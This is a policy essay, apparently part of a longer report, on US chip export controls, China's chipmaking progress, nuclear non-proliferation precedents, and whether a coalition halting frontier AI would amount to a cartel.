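SMIC's monthly capacity grew 56%, from about 714,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry chips) at the end of 2022 to 1.116 million by the third quarter of 2026. Its factories were running at 97.3% of capacity, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. These figures cover the whole company, which earns about 41% of its wafer revenue from consumer electronics, so they are weak evidence about AI chips. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, according to Ma (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

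Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", groups of tightly connected Ascend 910C chips (*Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, 2026). If each has the usual 384 chips, that is about 384,000 chips. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August, but that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei also raised the price of its newer 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage, according to the Russian business site Inc. Xu thinks Huawei now outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no data, and Beijing lets in few of Nvidia's better chips.

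Some of this output was made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get TSMC to make more than two million processor dies. Huawei also relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory. It has now designed its own and rates the 950DT's memory bandwidth at 4.0 terabytes a second, close to the H200's 4.8.

Chinese lithography has advanced faster than some forecasters expected. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna delivered China's first five domestic immersion machines, which chipmakers are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. In June, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put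 commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com. ASML sells more than 100 immersion machines a year, so five machines do not refute that forecast, but it now looks less likely to hold.

China is much further from replacing ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. In October the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source, which is only one part of such a machine. It did not switch the source on, but claimed an output of more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the start-up needs three to five more years to bring its source to market.

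### The gap with Nvidia

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's at FP8, a low-precision number format that speeds up AI work. It lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 quadrillion operations a second, but the chip reaches that speed only when it can skip zeros in the calculation. Otherwise it performs about 2 quadrillion.

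| Chip | Release | FP8 operations a second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 quadrillion | 4.8 terabytes a second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 quadrillion | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 quadrillion | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 quadrillion | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 quadrillion (preliminary) | 38.4 (preliminary) |

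Huawei's 2027 chip would therefore match the speed of an Nvidia chip that came out more than three years earlier. Its 2029 chip would be about 41% as fast as Nvidia's 2026 chip. Huawei plans to make its chips about seven times faster between 2026 and 2029, while Nvidia made its own almost nine times faster between 2023 and 2026. If both continue at those rates, the gap will not close.

The American lead in chips is larger in volume than in quality. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers probably produced about 100 times as many (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress how well the existing ones work. A company can produce more and still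 fall further behind, as in the projection mentioned earlier, where Huawei slips from 4% of Nvidia's output to 2% in a year.

During a halt, however, China's absolute output would matter more than its share, because an industry much smaller than Nvidia could already supply enough chips to break the halt. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At half the speed of an H100 each, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. DeepSeek wants them for running models, but Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027.

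### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have repeatedly said they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to training with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research.

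These companies want to import more chips and might exaggerate their shortage, but prices also suggest that chips are scarce. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow.

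Beijing is partly responsible for the chip shortage. The 600,000 H200s it has left waiting in Hong Kong have more than seven times the computing power of DeepSeek's planned Ascend installation. Beijing is accepting slower AI progress now in the hope of a stronger chip industry later.

Critics of the controls reply that Chinese developers have done well anyway. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as proof. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Nvidia could legally sell them to China until the US government tightened the rules in late 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence that the 2022 rules were loose than that pressure helped Chinese developers.

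Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) gives a stronger example, GLM-5, a model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) built entirely on domestic chips. This shows that China can make a capable model without Nvidia, but not that the controls helped it do so sooner. Brookings also argued in February that AI progress had plateaued, but models released since then have contradicted this.

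### What would have happened without the controls

Chhabra asks where China would be without the controls, but nobody can observe that. Researchers would normally compare a country under controls with a similar one without them, but no other country resembles China closely enough. The AI boom also began within weeks of the October 2022 rules and would have raised Chinese demand for chips even without the rules.

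Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined a narrower effect in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American suppliers, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the government had not targeted, and together lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. This supports the idea that controls give Chinese suppliers new customers, but the study did not measure whether those suppliers' technology improved faster.

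The analysis company TechInsights reported in July 2022 that SMIC was making chips with a 7-nanometre process, three months before the controls that critics often say spurred it on. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Both efforts therefore began before the October 2022 controls, but not before all American pressure. SMIC had been on an American blacklist since 2020 and could not buy ASML's best machines.

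Pressure could also slow a country down for years and then speed it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under open trade a country imports a million chips a year, and its own output starts at 50,000 and grows by 25% a year. Under pressure it imports only 200,000 a year, but its own output doubles every year.

| Year | Chips added with open trade | Chips added under pressure | Total so far with open trade | Total so far under pressure |
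|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050,000 | 250,000 | 1,050,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1,078,000 | 400,000 | 3,191,000 | 950,000 |
| 5 | 1,122,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,410,000 | 2,550,000 |
| 7 | 1,191,000 | 3,400,000 | 7,754,000 | 7,750,000 |
| 8 | 1,238,000 | 6,600,000 | 8,992,000 | 14,350,000 |

For seven years the country under pressure has fewer chips than it would have had under open trade, and after that it has more. If imports under open trade also grew, as they probably would, the country would take longer to catch up. If its factories could not keep doubling their output, it might never catch up.

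After four years of controls, China looks like a country in the early rows of the table. It is spending and producing more, but its AI developers still lack chips they would otherwise have bought. The evidence supports the claims about spending and output, but so far it goes against the claim that pressure brings AI developers to the frontier sooner. China's chip industry is harder to judge, because its progress in lithography might well have been slower if ASML had sold China everything it wanted.

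A coalition that needs two years to bring China in could therefore accept this side effect, but one that expects to hold out for decades should worry about the later rows.

### Iraq after 1981

The dates are clearer for Iraq's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no real weapons programme at the time and that the attack prompted it to start one in secret. According to a widely quoted estimate, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

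Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, nine and a half years later. Without the reactor, it had to enrich uranium by slow and difficult methods. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the UN imposed an embargo, it also began a crash project to build a bomb from reactor fuel, but did not finish in time.

Spending on the programme rose enormously, but it is unclear whether the attack on Osirak brought an Iraqi bomb closer. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from the reactor, so Iraq might have made little progress without the attack. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the secret programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon within a decade.

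Bombing a reactor is much harsher than refusing to sell chips, so the growth in Iraq's budget is a poor guide to how China would react to an embargo. Iraq's turn to secrecy is more instructive. Foreigners visited Osirak, which was a declared site, but the programme that followed stayed largely hidden until after the war. A coalition that drove Chinese developers from rented foreign data centres to secret domestic ones might slow them down but lose track of their progress.

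### The security dilemma

A step that one country takes to protect itself can look to another like preparation to dominate or attack it. The other country responds in kind, the first sees its fears confirmed, and both end up less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when neither side can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI chips fit the second condition well, because the same chips can train a medical model or a military one.

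American and Chinese statements already follow this pattern. Xu cites the controls as a reason for China to make its own chips. Chhabra sees Chinese self-reliance as part of a plan for "run-the-table dominance" and wants stricter controls. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the existing controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

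The 2025 Cairo Review essay warns that this could end in war. Like Katzke and Futerman, it says a government might attack a rival's project before it succeeds. China might also move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to building superintelligence with TSMC's chips. The essay also predicts that American policy will block progress between the two countries on AI safety. That was somewhat too pessimistic, since the 2026 talks began while the controls were still in force.

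### If the countries applying pressure had halted

China might interpret an embargo differently if the countries imposing it had stopped their own frontier AI work. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to want dominance or safety. Beijing would learn little from chip controls, because either kind of government might impose them. It would learn much more from a halt it could verify. If a government that wanted dominance were only a fifth as likely to halt as one that wanted safety, seeing the halt should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington wants dominance from 50% to about 17%.

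A verified halt would also remove the danger over Taiwan that the Cairo Review describes, since no American company would be using TSMC's chips to approach superintelligence. But Beijing would have to believe that no secret project continued, and it would have little reason to believe this if the allied coalition inspected only itself. The founders could let Chinese inspectors into their data centres before China joined, even though China would not yet have to admit the founders' inspectors.

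Some of China's motives would survive even a convincing halt. Xu objects to depending on foreigners for chips, and China would still depend on them even if their intentions were good. A halt by the allies should therefore do more to slow a Chinese race for superintelligence than to slow Chinese chipmaking. The halt would also give Beijing a chance to take the lead, which would tempt a government that wanted superintelligence for its own sake.

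### How to apply the pressure

| Form of pressure | Immediate effect | How the rival can prepare | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-off | A severe shortage | It has little time to stockpile | Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020 |
| Gradual tightening | Mild at first | It buys ahead and develops substitutes between steps | The controls since October 2022 |
| Standing offer of relief | Depends on whether the rival trusts the offer | It can accept, or buy a little while building its own | H200 licences since December 2025 |

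The United States announced in May 2020 that it would stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and deliveries ended that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It did not release a phone with an advanced domestic processor until August 2023, almost three years after the cut-off, and that processor was made with an older process than the one Huawei had lost access to. The delay was several times longer than the lead the allies have now. But Huawei now had a Chinese supplier, so a second cut-off would hurt it less.

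The gradual tightening of controls has given China repeated warnings. Its chipmakers bought machines while they could, and its AI companies rented chips abroad for years before the November 2026 rule. That rule may have more effect than its wording suggests, because some sellers of Nvidia chips have told cloud companies to drop Chinese customers (Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*). ASML's finance chief says the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA. ASML has an interest in saying this because it would lose sales, and China is already building the tools.

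The H200 licences offered China relief, but on poor terms. Washington could withdraw them at any time, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, so accepting them would have kept China behind and dependent. Beijing bought a few chips and continued its own programme. A halted coalition could offer better terms by giving China the same chips as its own members, under the same inspections, for as long as China respected the limits. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, and these terms would not require it.

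If the halt starts with a short lead, a sudden and complete cut-off combined with that offer would probably work better than years of small steps. The founders could publish the terms for relief well in advance but keep the cut-off date secret, so that China would have time to consider joining but not to stockpile.

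## The charge that the coalition is a cartel

Offering China equal terms would also help with a complaint that many other countries share. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit their output and keep newcomers out so they can charge high prices. Critics say the rich countries that lead in AI want to do something similar by keeping the best models and chips for themselves and forbidding everyone else to catch up, all in the name of safety.

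No country has halted AI yet, so these critics object to milder things, such as export controls, calls for slower development and private talks between the superpowers. A halt would strengthen their case, because it would make catching up illegal.

### Who makes the charge

The day after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groups, according to VOA (2026). Her colleague Lin Jian had already objected to "technological blockades" in July, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026). Xi warned the same week against stretching national security to cover AI, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

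China's government also distrusts the safety argument. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that when a journalist asked about calls by Amodei and Elon Musk to slow AI down, the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt AI governance. But China is poorly placed to speak for the excluded countries, since its AI industry is the second strongest in the world.

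Countries with much weaker AI industries have their own version of the charge. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told a conference in Shanghai that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", a remark quoted in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Iran wants every country to have fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and blames technology restrictions for widening the gap, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

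The Indian newspaper The Tribune says the United States and China have "built a private room for themselves" and warns that talks meant to prevent a crisis could become a way to set rules for everybody else. It calls for India to help define terms such as "capability threshold" before the two superpowers settle them alone.

China objects to being left out of the coalition, while Indian critics object to one made up of China and the United States. MIRI proposes a two-member council with China as a founder, which would answer China's objection but strengthen that of the Indian critics. A coalition of middle powers would be harder to accuse of being a cartel because its members have no frontier models to protect, though the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still have chip businesses.

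### China's alternative

China has given the critics an organisation to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

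The first signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). By 12 August, 38 countries had signed, none from the G7 or the European Union. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

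Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), examines the agreement in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian AI.

Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. WAICO has no permanent, independent body of scientists to advise members, and its rules do not limit how much of its funding can come from one donor. China could therefore pay for much of the work and shape proposals before members vote on them.

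The Chinese government has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are useful, but they don't include the computing power that Iran asked for. China is short of advanced chips, so an allied coalition could make a better offer.

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, another Pax Silica member, among WAICO's signatories, though RUSI calls Kazakhstan the only country in both. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*, it hopes Pax Silica will bring investment and technology. It expects WAICO to give it a say in international standards.

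In the summer the US government drafted a letter telling its partners to choose between the US and Chinese AI alliances, according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. The draft reportedly said, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The government had not sent it at the time of that report. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should be free to pick their own partners, Sajid (2026) reports in *China says nations free to choose AI models*. In November the Chinese ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

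This contest matters for enforcing a halt. The American rule on rented chips singled out five countries. The Standard lists three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, as WAICO members, and Sytnik says a fourth, Singapore, is considering an invitation. A coalition would need officials in these countries to inspect data centres and report suspicious customers, and those officials would have less reason to help a group they saw as a rich countries' cartel.

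### The bargain over nuclear weapons

Governments have tried before to limit a dangerous technology to a few countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members had to promise never to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material.

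In return, they received two promises. Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. The world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986 before falling to roughly 12,000 today.

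India refused to join the treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India called the test peaceful, and the test did not violate the treaty because India had never signed it.

Seven supplier countries responded by meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978. This was the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear states.

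Many developing countries thought the nuclear suppliers had changed the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after other countries had signed it. A country could keep every promise it had made under the treaty and still have its purchases controlled by a group it did not belong to. France helped write the group's first export rules, although it did not join the treaty until 1992.

After India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why deterrence should be essential for the five nuclear powers but illegitimate for India.

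Ten years later the suppliers made an exception for India. The United States wanted closer ties with India and persuaded the group to allow nuclear trade, over the objections of Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test again. It kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors outside inspection.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, supported the exemption partly because it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. But it gave India, which had nuclear weapons, much the same access to nuclear trade as countries that had given up the right to them. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. It has since blocked talks on ending the production of bomb material, partly on the grounds that imported fuel lets India save its own uranium for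 weapons.

### What the unequal bargain cost

Most countries joined the treaty anyway. It has 191 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had still set no date for disarming. Most countries evidently decided that they were safer if their neighbours had no nuclear weapons, even if the rules were unfair.

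The resentment did damage in other ways. Members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Brazil has refused the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in 1997, arguing that the nuclear powers should disarm first.

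Brazil's refusal is the most worrying precedent for a halt. The nuclear treaty could survive for decades with mostly the same inspections, but a halt would need tighter limits whenever better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous. If members felt cheated, they might stay in the coalition but refuse each new restriction.

Fairer terms might still not have brought India into the treaty. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Because of the 1967 cutoff, India could join only by disarming, and it still stayed out after the 2008 exemption. Its objection to inequality was probably sincere, but it also had a strategic reason to keep the bomb. A coalition should expect the same mix of motives from countries that refuse to halt.

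### Whether binding the founders is an answer

Supporters of a halt can reply that they are asking less of others than the nuclear powers did, because the coalition's founders would stop their own work before demanding that anyone else stop.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Halt modelled on MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders keep | Five countries keep their weapons | Owners keep the models they already have |
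| Whether the leaders may build more | Yes | No, nothing above the common limit |
| Who must accept inspections | Countries without nuclear weapons | Every member |
| Who can block a change to the rules | Each of the five nuclear powers | The United States and China at first |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft imposes the same training limits on every member. It also denies powerful chips to non-members "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Readers who fear superintelligence will find that reason convincing, but it won't reassure readers who suspect a cartel, because a cartel would give the same reason.

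The coalition could still be a cartel even if its rules bind the founders, because cartels bind their members too. OPEC members accept limits on their own oil production because scarcity raises the price. The better test is whether the founders would profit from the restrictions, and the answer differs for models, chips and control of the rules.

The founders would give up the most on models, since their companies could no longer sell anything better than they have now. But those companies would also be safe from new competitors, because the ceiling on training would stop a newcomer from matching their models and the halt would restrict the research on algorithms that might otherwise let it catch up. The halt's start date would then work much like the 1967 date in the nuclear treaty.

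Being shut out of training is less unfair than it sounds, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. An Indian company could still use a model nearly as good as an American one, while countries without nuclear weapons have no similar access to older bombs. Chips to run the models would be harder to get than the models themselves.

The cartel charge is therefore strongest for chips. The *Tentative Draft* restricts research into better chip designs and manufacturing, and it makes chipmaking machines hard to buy even for members, so a country without a chip industry would have little chance of starting one. MIRI's other draft would also allow a cap on chip production, and ordinary cartels limit output and keep out newcomers in the same way.

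Suppose, with invented numbers, that chipmakers sell ten million AI chips a year at $30,000 each and spend $10,000 making each one. Their profit is $200 billion. If a cap of six million chips pushed the price up to $45,000, their profit would rise to $210 billion on 40% fewer sales. The coalition could prevent that gain by taxing away the $15,000 price increase. Profits would then fall to $120 billion, and members would have $90 billion a year to spend on computing for poorer countries. A halt would also end the demand for training chips, so prices might fall instead. Even so, a promise to tax any windfall would show that the founders had not planned on one.

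Who controls the rules depends on the treaty. The *Tentative Draft* has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by the full membership. Nobody has a veto. Most decisions need eight votes if everyone attends, so the five permanent members would have to persuade at least three others. Exceptions to the training limits need ten votes, which the elected members could supply by themselves.

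That is much fairer than a council of two, though India would have no permanent seat. And the full membership, in which each country has one vote, could change the treaty's technical annexes only on the council's recommendation.

Enforcement would be less equal than voting. The *Tentative Draft* lets any member act against a project that breaks the rules, whoever runs it, with military force as a last resort. In practice, the United States could threaten a data centre in a small country, but hardly any country could threaten one in the United States. No voting rule can remove that difference, but the founders could reduce it by accepting inspections from countries they do not control and by placing some of their chips where they could not simply take them back.

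### Terms that could weaken the charge

| Choice | What would support the charge | What would weaken it | Main risk to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Exemptions for the founders' armed forces | The same ceiling for every project, including military ones | The founders may refuse to expose military secrets |
| Entry | A vote on each applicant | Admission for any country that passes a published inspection | A country could join for the chips and leave |
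| Computing power | Founders sell it when it suits them | A fixed share for every member | Inspectors have more sites to watch |
| Votes | Founders alone change the rules | Later members vote on the same terms | Slower decisions |
| Duration | Founders decide when the halt ends | Regular reviews by the whole membership | Countries may prepare to race once it ends |

Equal limits have to include equal inspections. Under the *Tentative Draft*, inspectors must treat sites differently according to how sensitive they are for national security. This may be necessary to get military data centres into the agreement. But the United States and China have many of the most sensitive sites, so other members would want to see the rules for inspecting them.

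Objective entry terms would prevent a single member from blocking an applicant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and China has blocked India's application since 2016, insisting that new members belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A halt coalition could instead admit any country that banned the work covered by the halt, declared its chip clusters and let inspectors confirm both. Members could suspend a country only for breaking one of these conditions. An allied government that disliked China would then have no right to keep it out.

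The coalition would also have to avoid making exceptions for powerful countries like the one the nuclear suppliers made in 2008. If it let India or China keep training larger models in return for signing, members that had stopped earlier would have received worse terms for cooperating sooner, and the next country to negotiate would know that waiting brings a better deal. The nuclear exception was harmful but bearable, whereas exempting one country able to build superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a halt.

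Sharing computing power would do more for most countries than a seat on a council. The nuclear treaty promised an exchange but didn't specify an amount, so suppliers could narrow the exchange later. In the *Tentative Draft*, richer members pay more of the agency's regular budget, but contributions to help others use safe AI are voluntary. A halt treaty could specify an amount. If the founders set aside 500,000 H100-equivalents for later members with three billion people in total, and divided them by population, India would get almost 250,000. Inspectors would monitor these chips like any others.

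India might still want to train its own models instead of renting foreign ones. The council can grant exceptions, so it could let India train a model for Indian languages under close inspection, provided the model was no more capable than existing ones. This would narrow the gap without advancing the frontier. But it would also teach more engineers how to train large models, a skill the coalition wants to keep rare. Nor can anybody predict exactly how capable a new model will be. The council would therefore have to grant few such exceptions, and each refusal would revive the cartel charge.

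Later members could have the most voting power on decisions where founders have the most to gain. Lowering the training limit might need only a simple majority, since that makes everyone safer. Raising it could need a majority of the founders and a separate majority of the later members. The founders could then react quickly to a new danger but could not loosen the rules on their own when their companies were ready to resume. The *Tentative Draft* gives the agency's director power to tighten limits immediately for 30 days, so the agency could respond to a breakthrough before a larger council met.

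An end date would reassure countries that the ban was not permanent, but if the halt were set to expire in ten years, companies would spend the ninth preparing to race. A review every five years would be safer. Scientists from member countries could report on whether anyone had learned to control more capable AI, and the halt would continue unless members voted to lift it.

The members would also have to agree in advance on what happens after the halt. American and Chinese companies would probably still have most of the chips and experienced engineers, so they would be the first to build more powerful systems. Countries that had given up their chance to catch up could then be as far behind as before, or further. The founders could promise these countries a share in any system that members later judged safe to build, and write that access into the treaty before the halt begins, while the founders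 still need their signatures.
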